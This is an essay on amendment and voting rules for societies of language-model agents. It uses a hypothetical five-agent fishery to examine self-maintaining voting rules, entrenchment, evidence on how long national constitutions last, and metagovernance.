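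There is little direct evidence on how large c is for agents built on one model. Agents that share a model can want different things, as the profit-maximising newcomer in Piatti and colleagues' fishery did, but agents with different goals can still make the same mistake. When Luke's group settled on its ten-ton limit, nobody in the transcript objected that the lake might not be full. One transcript is weak evidence, but a higher threshold would not catch a mistake that all the agents share.

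Another reason to worry is that agents run by the same model probably share some of its tendencies, since crime rates in Wang and colleagues' simulations differed widely between populations run by different models.

Near-unanimous voting, such as agents showed in the simulation Emergence World, can result from competence as well as copying. Five independent agents that are each right 98% of the time would all vote the right way on 90% of proposals. To tell competence from copying, an experimenter would need proposals known in advance to be good or bad, and would have to compare how often the agents vote unanimously with how often independent agents would. For example, if each agent approved 70% of the good proposals, five independent agents would all approve 17% of them. If all five instead approved 60%, c would be about 0.8.

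Buchanan and Tullock warned that their argument has little relevance for a society divided sharply enough to produce permanent coalitions. Five agents from one developer could be such a coalition in a society that also has agents from other developers.

A second vote, which the fishery requires for changes to the three-vote rule, helps only if the copies reach a fresh shared judgement each month. It then cuts the share of bad amendments that pass from 30% to 9%, but also cuts the share of good ones from 70% to 49%. If the copies read the same arguments and repeat the same mistake, the second vote changes nothing. Requiring votes from agents built on different models seems more promising, provided the models don't share the mistake.

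### Promises that a majority can repeal

Suppose four agents ask the fifth to stop fishing for a month so they can share its ten tons. In return, the group adopts a rule that gives the fifth agent 20 tons the following month. When that month comes, all four would gain by repealing the rule, and they have enough votes whether repeal takes three or four. The fifth agent therefore has good reason to refuse the deal, even if the others need the fish so badly that the deal would benefit everyone.

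*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues, using the case of the English Crown, that people lend and invest less when rulers can revise their promises at will, because lenders and investors allow for the risk. Rulers who care about future loans have some reason to keep their word. But rulers fighting for survival in an expensive war care much less about the future, and North and Weingast note a long history of broken agreements under that kind of pressure.

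The loan of 1617 was typical of the period. James I raised about £100,000 for one year at 10%. When the year was up he paid the interest, refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown paid no interest for several years after that, cut the rate to 8% on its own authority and repaid the loan only in 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Parliament represented wealth holders, who had the most to lose from a default. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40% of national output. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the decade and 3% in the 1730s. A government that borrows more would normally have to pay higher interest, so North and Weingast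 infer that lenders saw much less risk.

The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one country before and after a revolution. In the same years, the government founded the Bank of England, set aside particular taxes to pay interest on particular loans, and fought a war that raised its need for money. These changes fit North and Weingast's account, but they make it hard to isolate the effect of Parliament's veto. Murrell (2009) calls the English Bill of Rights insignificant in the subtitle of *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*. He contrasts North and Weingast's account with Friedrich Hayek's view that the changes merely summed up earlier developments.

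If the argument is right, it supports requiring consent from those whose interests a rule protects, which is narrower than a high threshold for every amendment. Lenders were safer because people who shared their interests had to agree to any change. In the fishery, the equivalent rule would let the group repeal the fifth agent's 20 tons only with that agent's consent, while three votes could still change the general limit. The fifth agent could abuse this veto. If the fish stock suddenly fell, the agent could demand a lot in return for giving up its claim, which is the hold-out problem again.

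North and Weingast add that a constitution has to be self-enforcing: the main parties must still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it. The Crown accepted the new limits partly because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove the king, and partly because it agreed to provide enough tax revenue. An operator that can edit the fishery's rules whenever it likes is in much the same position as the Crown before 1688, and vetoes among the agents don't restrain it.

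### Entrenchment under deep uncertainty

All these calculations assume that someone can estimate how often bad amendments will come up and how much harm they will do. Ghoroghi considers cases where nobody can. Energy prices, the climate and regulation over the 25 years after a building's renovation are subject to deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties can't agree even on the probabilities. Ghoroghi therefore proposes treating entrenchment as a design variable. The designer should decide which rules belong at which level and how hard each level should be to amend, so that rules that will need revision are easy to change and those that must last are protected.

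In Ghoroghi's office building, the harder amendment procedure covers the temperature ceiling, the cooling plant's safety limits, the cap on the building's power use and the building's carbon budget. It is a little surprising that all four get the same procedure, because the temperature ceiling protects occupants who take no part in the negotiations, while the power cap comes from an agreement with the grid. If some rules can be made harder to amend than others, these four might well need different levels of entrenchment.

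The proposal also leaves out most of what a designer would have to write down. It has no formula for how difficult an amendment is, and it doesn't specify how much notice an amendment to an entrenched rule needs or how a class of parties with many members consents. Ghoroghi acknowledges the larger gap. Earlier frameworks can express any degree of entrenchment, but they have no theory of which degree to choose, and the paper lists how to match shocks to constitutional levels as an open research question.

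Ghoroghi points to a decision rule that could help, called maxmin expected utility. The designer considers every set of probabilities that seems plausible, finds the worst expected result of each option across those sets, and picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. If every possible set of probabilities seems plausible, this means judging each option by its worst possible outcome.

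The table uses the five independent voters as an example and gives the expected loss from one good and one bad proposal in three imagined futures. In the first, the lake stays steady, and passing a bad amendment causes a loss of 10 while missing a good one causes a loss of 1. In the second, the fish suddenly start to breed at a different rate, and the two losses are swapped. In the third, a bad amendment does permanent damage, so passing it causes a loss of 100, while missing a good one causes a loss of 1.

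| Future | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady lake | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Sudden change in breeding | 1.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Permanent damage | 16.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

If the designer considers only the first two futures, three votes have the best worst case, at 1.8. A designer who thinks a steady lake is more than about 75% likely would choose four votes instead. With the third future included, the worst cases become 16.5, 4.7 and 8.3, so four votes become the cautious choice too. Maxmin removes the need to agree on probabilities, but the parties still have to agree on which futures to consider, and they could argue about that just as fiercely.

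No single threshold does well in all three futures, which is a good argument for having more than one level. The catch limit has to change with the stock, so it belongs at the level that is easiest to amend. A rule that seems safe to entrench can depend on an unexamined fact about the environment. For example, the clause that no agent's limit may exceed a tenth of the current stock keeps legal fishing from shrinking the stock only while the fish double every month. If they grew by half instead, a stock of 80 tons would lose 40 to legal fishing and recover to just 60.

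### What national constitutions show

Countries have tried a wide range of amendment procedures. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), the largest study of how long constitutions last, identified 792 constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The study estimates that more than half of all constitutions last less than 20 years.

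The study counts a change as an amendment if the people making it followed the constitution's own procedure, and as a replacement if they didn't. The distinction is partly formal, since South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, but replacements usually change more than amendments do. Across 92 features of the texts, a new constitution correlated with its predecessor at 0.53, while an amended text correlated with the earlier version at 0.98.

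Elkins and colleagues found that flexible amendment procedures helped constitutions to survive. They argue that a head of government who wants to go beyond the constitution's limits, perhaps because of a war or an economic crisis, can amend the constitution, obtain a favourable interpretation of it, or set it aside. The easier it is to amend, the less reason there is to set it aside. A constitution and its amendment procedure may therefore last longer when the rules in the text are easier to change. This doesn't necessarily benefit citizens, since the amendment may give the leader exactly the power that the old text withheld.

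Huq reports in *The Function of Article V* that comparative studies find rigid constitutions to be rare and strongly associated with failure. The United States is an obvious exception, since its constitution has lasted more than two centuries even though Article V makes it hard to amend. Huq argues that Article V may have played an important role.

The link between flexibility and survival might not be causal. Countries choose their own amendment procedures, and a country whose parties cooperate easily could have a constitution that is both flexible and durable. The way researchers measure flexibility can add to this problem. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis, 2021) reports that the same three researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, used an index that combined the formal procedure with how often countries actually amended. A country that amended often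 because its parties cooperated would then score as flexible, whatever its constitution required.

Researchers also disagree about whether a harder procedure leads to fewer amendments. The political scientist Donald Lutz found in 1994 that it did. He compared the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries, and scored each amendment procedure mainly by the majorities it required. But Tsebelis notes that a later researcher, Astrid Lorenz, could not apply Lutz's index to new countries. Indexes of difficulty also correlate poorly with one another, with only three pairs above 0.5.

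In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton analyzed data on 790 constitutions and found that the formal procedure never had a statistically significant effect on the rate of amendment. The estimated effect often ran opposite to the expected direction. A better predictor was amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

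That measure is the weak point. It contains no information about anyone's attitudes, and it may partly reflect the amendment rule rather than culture, since countries that replace their constitution often keep the old rule, as Blake, Cozza and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*. It also produces strange results for some countries. The United States never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, so *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that its amendment culture would count as "fossilized" on this measure. In *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, Tarabar and Young instead used survey-based measures of culture, with up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, and found more amendments in individualistic societies and in those more comfortable with uncertainty.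 Blake and colleagues object that those surveys covered employees of IBM subsidiaries in the 1960s and 1970s.

Tsebelis also criticizes the null result for including dictatorships, where the written procedure may not bind anyone, and for counting trivial amendments the same as important ones. The result also rests on the assumption that amendments should increase steadily with flexibility, whereas Tsebelis expects a flexible procedure to permit amendments without causing them. Rigid constitutions should then all have few important amendments, while the number in flexible ones should vary widely. Tsebelis finds this pattern using an index of 94 democracies and amendments weighted by significance.

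Blake and colleagues found the same pattern with Tsebelis's index and survey data from 57 democracies. Countries with more rigid constitutions amended them less, while those with more political trust and civic activism amended them more. India and Spain both have flexible procedures, in the 10th and 13th percentiles for rigidity, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. India also ranks well above Spain for trust in government, courts and parties. This comparison is suggestive, but the two countries also differ in their histories and in many other ways.

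On balance, the evidence favours Tsebelis's view that the formal rule limits how much a constitution can change, while other factors determine how much it does change. For example, five voters under a four-vote rule pass 92% of good amendments if each approves a good amendment with probability 0.9, but only 19% if that probability is 0.5. Designers who copy a threshold from one agent society to another should therefore expect a different rate of change if the agents run on a different model, and would do well to test the rule with the agents that will use it.

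## Whether a voting rule survives votes on itself

When three of the five fishers voted to require four votes for every future change, they used the three-vote rule to abolish the three-vote rule. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in 1969 that no rule can lawfully do this. Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, sets out Ross's argument as an inference, which runs as follows for the fishery:

1. A change of rule is valid if and only if at least three agents vote for it.
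2. Three agents have voted for a new rule, under which a change is valid if and only if at least four agents vote for it.
3. The new rule is therefore valid.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, because a later change with exactly three votes would pass under the old rule but fail under the new one. An inference can't be valid if its premises are consistent and its conclusion contradicts one of them. Ross held that new law gets its authority from older law through a valid inference, so on this view the four-vote rule never became law.

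Most people reply that the two rules were never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new rule still has to get its authority from the old one, and that the two statements contradict each other whatever their dates. He avoided the contradiction by assuming an unwritten rule above the constitution: obey the authority that the constitution sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. The amending clause changes under this higher rule, so it never has to change itself. Suber objects that this requires one rule that nobody can ever change.

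Suber also points out that 47 American states have changed the amending clauses of their own constitutions, and that no court has struck down any of these changes. Suber concludes that the contradiction is real but does no legal harm, because law is whatever people accept as law and need not be logically consistent.

Ross's solution describes software rather well. The program that runs the fishery stores the quota as q(t) and reads the current value whenever it counts votes. The instruction to read the current value serves as Ross's unwritten rule, and it stays the same when q changes from three to four. Overwriting a stored number involves no contradiction, and the unchangeable rule that Suber objected to is the code that the agents can't edit.

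Suber's answer is more useful when someone replaces that code without following the procedure. The Articles of Confederation required all 13 American states to agree to an amendment, but the Constitution of 1787, by its own terms, needed only nine to ratify it. Suber cites the legal scholar Thomas Reed Powell's argument that the Constitution was not established until all 13 had ratified it, two years after the ninth. The new government was already operating by then, which suggests that acceptance mattered more than the old amending clause. An operator that installs a new program in the fishery without a vote would also rely on acceptance.

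Agents might also try to use their amending power to limit that power permanently, for instance by making the ten-ton limit unamendable. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a self-embracing power, which its holder can use to give up part of that power, from a continuing power, which its holder cannot reduce. Suber argues that the paradox arises with either kind. A programmer still has to choose one, because the software will either accept a proposal to delete the amendment procedure or reject it.

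### The vote on the voting rule

A rule that can lawfully replace itself will last only if the voters don't want to replace it. Gafni (2026), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, turns this into a precise test with four ingredients:

- A voting rule f takes the votes of n agents, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and returns 1 if the proposal passes and 0 if it fails.
- A belief is a probability for each possible pattern of votes, v, on a future proposal.
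- The utility of rule f to agent i is the probability that the outcome matches the agent's own vote: u_i(f) = Pr[f(v) = v_i].
- When someone proposes to replace f with another rule g, agent i votes yes if u_i(g) is greater than u_i(f), and no if it is smaller. The list of these votes is c(f, g).

The rule f is self-maintaining if f(c(f, g)) = 0 for every permitted alternative g. Agents use f to decide whether to replace f, so a proposal that most agents like can fail and one that most dislike can pass. If agent 1 decides everything under f, for example, only agent 1's vote on replacing f matters.

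Sometimes an agent is equally likely to win under both rules, and Gafni considers two ways of dealing with this. Under worst-case tie-breaking, indifferent agents may vote either way, and the current rule has to survive however they vote. Under status-quo precedence, they vote to keep the current rule. Gafni thinks the worst case suits questions about the long run, because over enough time any way of breaking a tie may occur.

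### Three agents, four rules

Suppose a society has three agents, and each is as likely to support a future proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others. There are then eight equally likely patterns of votes. Under simple majority, agent 1 loses only when both other agents vote the opposite way. That happens in two of the eight patterns, so its chance of winning is 3/4. If agents 1 and 2 must both agree before anything passes, agent 1 loses only when it votes yes and agent 2 votes no. This also happens in two patterns, so its chance of winning is again 3/4.

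| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 must both agree | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1 or agent 2 suffices | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Agent 1 decides alone | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If indifferent agents may vote for change, three votes can lead from majority rule to dictatorship:

1. Someone proposes that agents 1 and 2 must both agree. They are indifferent, and agent 3 is opposed. If agents 1 and 2 both vote yes, the proposal passes by two votes to one.
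2. Someone proposes that agent 1 or agent 2 should suffice. Both are again indifferent, and if both vote yes, the proposal has the two votes it needs.
3. Agent 1 proposes to decide alone. Agent 2 votes no, but a single yes from agent 1 is now enough.

The process stops there, because no other rule would let agent 1 win every time.

The result is different if indifferent agents keep the status quo. When any two of the three agents agree, both win under majority rule. When they disagree, exactly one of them wins under any rule. No alternative can therefore raise both agents' chances of winning, so at most one agent ever votes to leave majority rule. This holds for any belief the agents share about how they will vote, even if the odds are uneven or the votes aren't independent.

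The path to dictatorship also depends on allowing the rule "agent 1 or agent 2 suffices", under which a proposal and its opposite both pass if agent 1 supports one and agent 2 supports the other. A designer could ban every rule under which two opposing sides can both win. If the designer also requires that an extra yes vote never defeats a proposal and that a unanimous vote always prevails, only 11 rules are left for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 could still exclude agent 3 in step 1, but the only change they could both accept after that would be a return to majority. The ban also seems sensible because without it a society could pass conflicting limits, such as six tons and ten tons, at the same meeting.

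### Equal votes and unequal votes

The best-known result in this field supports majority rule. Barbera and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, consider only rules that give every voter an equal say, so a rule is defined by the number of votes a change requires. Each voter independently supports change with its own probability. If this probability is the same for every voter and the number of voters is odd, simple majority is the only rule that survives a vote on itself.

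If all voters are alike, they prefer a simple majority to a high threshold, even when each supports only one change in a hundred. Barbera and Jackson explain that each voter is more likely to be on the larger side than on the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win.

When voters differ, every threshold, including a simple majority, can be voted out. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters, who could be the five fishers. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each support half of all proposed changes, agent 4 supports three in eight, and agent 5 supports three in sixteen. If three votes are required, agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer two and have enough votes to make the change. If two votes are required, agents 4 and 5 have enough to raise the threshold back to three. Thresholds of one, four and five also lose to neighbouring thresholds, so the society could keep changing its rule forever. But lowering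 the threshold from three to two improves agents 1, 2 and 3's chance of winning by only one part in 512, which real agents might not notice. Barbera and Jackson also prove that a stable threshold always exists if the society rules out thresholds below a majority. In this example, the stable threshold would be three.

In 2000, Koray proved a much bleaker result. In Koray's model, voters rank voting rules by the choices those rules would make, and a rule is self-selective if it picks itself from any list of rules that includes it. With at least three options, dictatorship is the only self-selective rule that follows unanimous wishes and treats all options alike. The proof uses Arrow's theorem, which shows that only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions on voting. Hermida-Rivera and Kerman later extended Koray's result to choices between two options.

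Requiring a rule to treat all options alike is a strong demand for a constitution, because it excludes any rule that favours the status quo, as every supermajority rule does. Barbera and Jackson use a weaker requirement, under which a rule only has to avoid losing to a challenger.

Gafni drops both Koray's requirement and Barbera and Jackson's restriction to equal votes. The table lists the main results for rules under which an extra yes vote never makes a proposal fail and a unanimous vote always prevails.

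| What the rule has to survive | Indifferent agents may vote either way | Indifferent agents keep the current rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one shared belief | Every rule under which two opposing sides can't both win | Every rule |
| Every shared belief | No rule | Dictatorship, majority among three members, or one veto holder who needs a partner |
| Independent votes at even odds | Dictatorship only | The rules in the cell above, and possibly others |

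Nearly any voting rule can last somewhere, because some set of expectations supports it and a society with those expectations will keep it (top row). The middle row applies when a designer doesn't know what the agents will expect, or worries that their expectations will change. A rule then survives only if some pair of agents gets its way whenever the two agree, or if one agent always gets its way. Azrieli and Kim found the same short list in 2016 for weighted voting under different assumptions, and Gafni takes this as a sign that the list is robust.

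Simple majority is on the list for three agents, but not for five. If each of five agents is equally likely to favor or oppose a proposal, independently of the others, each gets the outcome it wants 11/16 of the time under simple majority, or about 69%. If three of them form a committee that decides everything by majority, each member gets the outcome it wants 75% of the time and each outsider 50%. The three prefer the committee, and they have the three votes needed to set it up. Status-quo precedence doesn't prevent this, because nobody is indifferent. Once the committee exists, the outsiders have no vote on replacing it, and no two of its members would both prefer the same alternative.

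The result differs from Barbera and Jackson's because the committee rule singles out three agents by name, and Barbera and Jackson don't allow such rules. Gafni confirms that simple majority is again the only stable rule if every rule must treat the agents equally, their votes are independent and equally likely to favour change, and indifferent agents vote to keep the status quo. Equal treatment is easy to enforce in software. In the fishery, the variable q(t) holds a number from one to five, so no proposal to change it can name a particular agent.

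Even with equal treatment, some beliefs about future proposals can lead agents to vote out majority rule. Suppose the five fishers foresee three equally likely proposals. Agents 4 and 5 support all three, and agents 1, 2 and 3 each support a different one. Under the three-vote rule, every proposal passes, and agents 1, 2 and 3 each win only a third of the time. Under a four-vote rule, every proposal would fail, and each of them would win two-thirds of the time. So agents 1, 2 and 3 vote to replace the three-vote rule with the four-vote rule, and they outvote agents 4 and 5 by three to two. The fishers who feared that their catch limit would creep upwards made the same change.

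A unanimity rule survives a vote on its own repeal only if at least one agent votes against repeal. When each of five agents is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, each gets the outcome it voted for only 53% of the time under unanimity, since most proposals fail. All five would prefer simple majority, so they would vote unanimously to switch. An agent like Luke, who votes against everything, would block the switch. Gafni compares abandoning unanimity with the European Union's move from unanimity to qualified majority in many policy areas under the Treaty of Lisbon.

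### Agents that look ahead

Agents in the basic model compare two rules and ignore what the new rule might lead to. Looking further ahead can make them more cautious. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2012) gives the example of an absolute monarchy whose elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But the middle class would then gain power and use it to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes least. An elite that cares enough about the future therefore keeps the absolute monarchy. More generally, the paper shows that an arrangement can be stable, even when it is bad for everyone, because the alternatives that people prefer are unstable.

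Gafni adds foresight in a similar way. A group that is able to change the rule does so only if all its members prefer the rule where the process eventually ends. Any rule that survives with status-quo precedence in the basic model also counts as stable here, and foresight can add others. Gafni searched all the weighted voting rules for small groups of agents that vote independently at even odds:

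| Agents | Weighted voting rules | Stable without foresight | Added by foresight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,683 | 80 | 86 |

One rule for five agents that survives only if they have foresight gives agent 5 two votes and the others one each, and requires four votes out of six. Agent 5 then wins about 81% of the time and the others 62.5%. The other four could adopt simple majority, which would give each of them 69%, and without foresight they would. With foresight, they see that three agents could then vote to set up a three-member committee, which would leave at least one of the four outside it with 50%. Because the four can't all gain in the end, they keep the original rule.

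Simple majority among five agents doesn't survive even when the agents look ahead. Three agents who plan a committee don't need to worry about later changes, because the committee is stable. The average chance of winning is 69% under simple majority, 66% under the rule with the extra vote and 65% under the committee, so the agents still end up somewhat worse off overall than they started.

These results assume that agents can work out which of 1,683 rules are stable and that they all reach the same answer. Gafni used a program to do this for five agents, but an LLM agent that votes moments after reading a proposal may do much less reasoning. A designer could run the calculation and show agents the result before they vote, which would make the assumption more realistic.

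### A separate rule for amendments

In the fishery, an ordinary proposal needs three agents' votes to pass, and a change to that threshold needs four. Barbera and Jackson call it "dangerously simplistic" to use one rule for both, and prove that using separate rules can always produce stability. Simple majority for ordinary decisions survives in any society they consider if changing it requires unanimity. With an odd number of voters, requiring all but one to agree is also enough.

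Requiring four votes out of five to change the voting rule is therefore just enough to protect simple majority in the fishery, even against rules that treat agents unequally. If at least three of any four agents agree, they are a majority of the five and win. If the four split two against two, two of them win under any rule. Simple majority therefore already gives the four as many wins in total as any rule could, so no alternative can make all of them better off. The three agents who want a committee are one vote short, whatever beliefs the agents share about the future. As before, this works only if indifferent agents keep the status quo. At even odds, four agents would be indifferent between simple majority and a rule that ignores the fifth agent and requires three votes among the four, and they could adopt that rule if they all voted yes.

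A two-thirds requirement for changing the voting rule can fail to protect majority rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, five of 16 voters support almost no changes and the other 11 support nearly all of them. The 11 want to lower the threshold for ordinary votes to below a majority, and they can, because they make up more than two-thirds of the voters. Barbera and Jackson show that a two-thirds requirement does protect majority rule if at least a third of the voters don't want a lower threshold and at least a third don't want a higher one.

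The amendment rule can also require a smaller share of the vote than the rule it is supposed to protect. Until 2000, Californian school bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the vote, but a proposition to change this requirement needed only a simple majority. That year, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% and lowered the requirement to 55%.

Gafni proves a more general result about unanimity. If amendments need everyone's consent and indifferent agents keep the status quo, an ordinary voting rule survives every shared belief exactly when no alternative could make every agent strictly better off. Simple majority with an odd number of agents meets this condition. So do many forms of weighted voting, including rule by a committee with an odd number of members, so a unanimity requirement protects whatever distribution of power exists on the day it takes effect. (It also blocks good amendments,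 the cost that Buchanan and Tullock weighed.)

*In the Beginning There Were n Agents*, a 2021 paper by Ben Abramowitz, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon, starts with a group that has no voting rule yet. It derives a decision rule that also covers its own amendment from a few axioms that the members could be expected to accept. *How to Amend a Constitution?*, from the same year, gives axioms for changing supermajority requirements. Such work is useful for founding a society, because somebody has to justify the rule for the first vote. Self-maintenance tests a separate question, whether the agents would later want to keep the rule.

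Gafni is sceptical of separate amendment rules despite having proved that they work. Ordinary votes can settle budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and a majority that controls these can make the higher rule ineffective. Three fishers who can't set up a committee could still use ordinary votes to give themselves 16 tons each and the other two one ton each. They could also suspend the other two from voting by an ordinary vote. If the constitution requires 80% of the agents entitled to vote, rather than four agents, the remaining three could then change any rule they liked.

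This is a serious objection, but it is easier to answer in software than in a state. The designer can list what an ordinary vote may change and have the program reject everything else. In the fishery, the list might contain only a single catch limit for all five agents, so an ordinary vote couldn't change who votes or who maintains the vote-counting code. The list gets harder to write as the society takes on more tasks, and open-ended powers such as emergency measures are the hardest to list.

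### How well the model fits software agents

Some of the assumptions are more realistic for software than for people. In software, the voting rule is a function from votes to outcomes, and the program applies it exactly. The designer can also decide which alternatives agents may propose. Other assumptions are doubtful, and the one about indifference probably matters most.

Five copies of an agent that always vote alike are always on the winning side under any rule that passes what everyone supports and rejects what everyone opposes. Their utility is 1 under simple majority, unanimity and rule by a single copy, so they are indifferent to any change among such rules. Whether the constitution survives then depends entirely on how agents vote when they are indifferent. Copies of a language model inclined to approve any proposal could vote to replace majority rule with dictatorship, even if none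 of them wanted power. The theory can't predict how indifferent agents will vote, but an experimenter could measure it by asking agents to vote on replacing a rule with another that serves them equally well.

The software can't simply impose status-quo precedence either, because a yes vote from an indifferent agent looks like any other yes vote. The designer could count abstentions as votes against change and tell agents to abstain when they have no preference. That instruction is easy to give, though agents may not always follow it.

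The definition of utility is also narrow, because every vote counts equally and winning is the only goal. Gafni notes that a belief can also represent importance, so an agent that cares about only one coming decision can put all the weight on it. But the main theorems assume that all agents share the same belief, and a fisher told to maximise its own profit would probably weigh the coming votes very differently from one told to preserve the lake.

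Agents with a common task may care more about making the right decision than about winning. Gafni covers this in an extension where part of an agent's utility is the chance that the group decides correctly. The rest, a fraction λ, is the agent's share of whatever the ruling group can take for itself, divided equally among the ruling group's members.

For the fishery, suppose each agent judges correctly 70% of the time. A majority vote among five agents is then right 84% of the time, and one among three is right 78% of the time, so excluding two agents makes decisions worse but gives the remaining three a larger share. By this formula, the three will exclude the others if λ is above about 0.28. If each agent is right 90% of the time, the group loses less accuracy by shrinking, and the threshold falls to about 0.13. More capable agents may therefore have less reason to keep a broad vote, unless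 they share a goal and have little to divide.

In larger groups, the rule a society starts with can also matter. With agents that are right 60% of the time and λ at 0.6, Gafni finds that a dictatorship, a small oligarchy and a committee of 217 are all stable. A society that starts with a single ruler therefore keeps one, even though a broad vote would also be stable. At λ = 0.9, the large committee is no longer stable. This is only one formula for what agents want, but it suggests that a designer who wants broad participation should start with it and not expect it to develop later.

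The closest thing to a field test comes from decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote with tradable tokens and whose software carries out the results. Gafni cites a study of four large DAOs in which the three or four biggest token holders could decide almost every vote if they agreed, and another study which found that DAOs were becoming more centralised over time. Gafni suggests that the theory may explain these findings, but they support it only weakly, because DAO members can buy votes and the model leaves out trade. A few rich buyers could produce the same concentration without anyone voting to change the rule.

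## Who may change the rules

The fishery's four-vote rule protects simple majority only because it counts the votes of all five agents. Somebody decided that those five would vote, and that the agents' owners, the software's operator and the people who eat the fish would not. A threshold can't settle who should have a say, because it only counts the votes of those already admitted as voters. Scholars of public administration call the work of setting up and steering a decision process metagovernance.

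### Governing the governing process

*Governance and Metagovernance* (Jessop, 2002) describes three ways to coordinate people who depend on one another: trade in a market, orders in a hierarchy and negotiation in a network. Markets may waste resources, hierarchies may miss their goals, and networks may talk without acting. A metagovernor can redesign a market, reorganise a hierarchy or change the conditions under which a network runs itself. It can also alter the mix of the three, which Jessop calls "collibration".

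Suppose the five fishers argue every month and never agree on a limit. A constitutional amendment could lower the number of votes required. A metagovernor could replace voting, for instance with a tradable six-ton permit for each agent or a program that calculates the limit from the fish stock. A revision rule sets out how to use one method of deciding, while metagovernance also covers the choice of method.

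Some of its instruments aren't rules. *Metagoverning Collaborative Innovation in Governance Networks* (Sørensen and Torfing, 2017) studies public bodies that solve problems together with companies and voluntary groups. Politicians and public managers can steer such a network by framing its task, which includes setting its objectives, telling a particular story about the problem and paying for some strategies but not others. They can also design the arenas where its members meet. An operator that added "a village depends on this lake" to every fisher's prompt would be framing the task, and could change the next vote without changing any rule.

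Sørensen and Torfing warn that a network needs some freedom to set its own purpose and methods, or its members lose their reason to take part. An LLM agent may not lose interest as a volunteer does, but its owner can withdraw it from the network.

Kooiman and Jentoft (2009), in *Meta-governance*, separate decisions about substance, such as how much of a resource to use, from decisions about the governing system. They argue that a group should openly debate and adopt principles for the governing system, because this makes hard decisions about substance easier. If the fishers had agreed in advance that every cut would fall equally on all five, they would only have to decide the size of the cut when the stock suddenly dropped.

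One objection is that metagovernance only moves the question of control up one level. If an operator governs how the agents govern, somebody has to govern the operator. Jessop's account doesn't answer this objection. In it, metagovernors seek the best outcome from their own point of view, and states open, close and rearrange governance partly for political advantage. Jessop also concedes that metagovernance, like every practice, is likely to fail. The concept is still useful for describing a fishery, because an operator that can rewrite all five prompts may have more influence than the five voters together, and a list of voting rules would leave the operator out.

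### Several centres that check one another

Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and collaborator, offered a different answer to who controls the controller. In 1961 he, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas as polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. They argued that the overlapping cities and districts, which reformers wanted to merge, could compete, make contracts with each other and take their conflicts to court. Elinor Ostrom later compared police departments and found that large ones did not outperform smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

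In a polycentric fishery, the agents could set the catch limit, their owners could set the voting rule, and an independent monitor could publish the size of the stock. The operator would run the software but need the owners' signatures to edit it. The parties would check one another instead of each answering to the one above, so none would have final authority over everything, but they could deadlock. The checks also fail if the parties collude, or if one company owns both the monitor and three of the agents. Someone also still has to decide how to divide the powers initially.

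Ostrom's eighth principle, nested enterprises, applies a similar idea at several scales. The agents on one lake could set their own limit, while a body representing several lakes managed the river connecting them.

Independent centres can also compete for members. Frey and colleagues describe privately run servers for the game Minecraft, most of which have one administrator with complete control. Players who dislike the rules can leave for another server, so administrators have a strong reason to listen to them. Long-lived communities can have two users or 2,000.

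The same mechanism works badly for cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin processes payments in blocks of limited size. Miners, who add the blocks, profit from small blocks because scarce space raises fees, while buyers and sellers would prefer larger ones. Bitcoin has no built-in procedure for settling the dispute. Its users can only fork it, which means copying the code, changing it and trying to persuade everyone to move to the new currency. A currency is worth more when more people use it, so a user who switches alone ends up with a less valuable one.

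Agents could probably switch marketplaces in seconds, so the threat of leaving might be an effective check on marketplace operators. That depends on what the agents can take with them. An agent that has spent a year building a reputation in one marketplace may be as reluctant to leave it as a Bitcoin holder is to leave Bitcoin.

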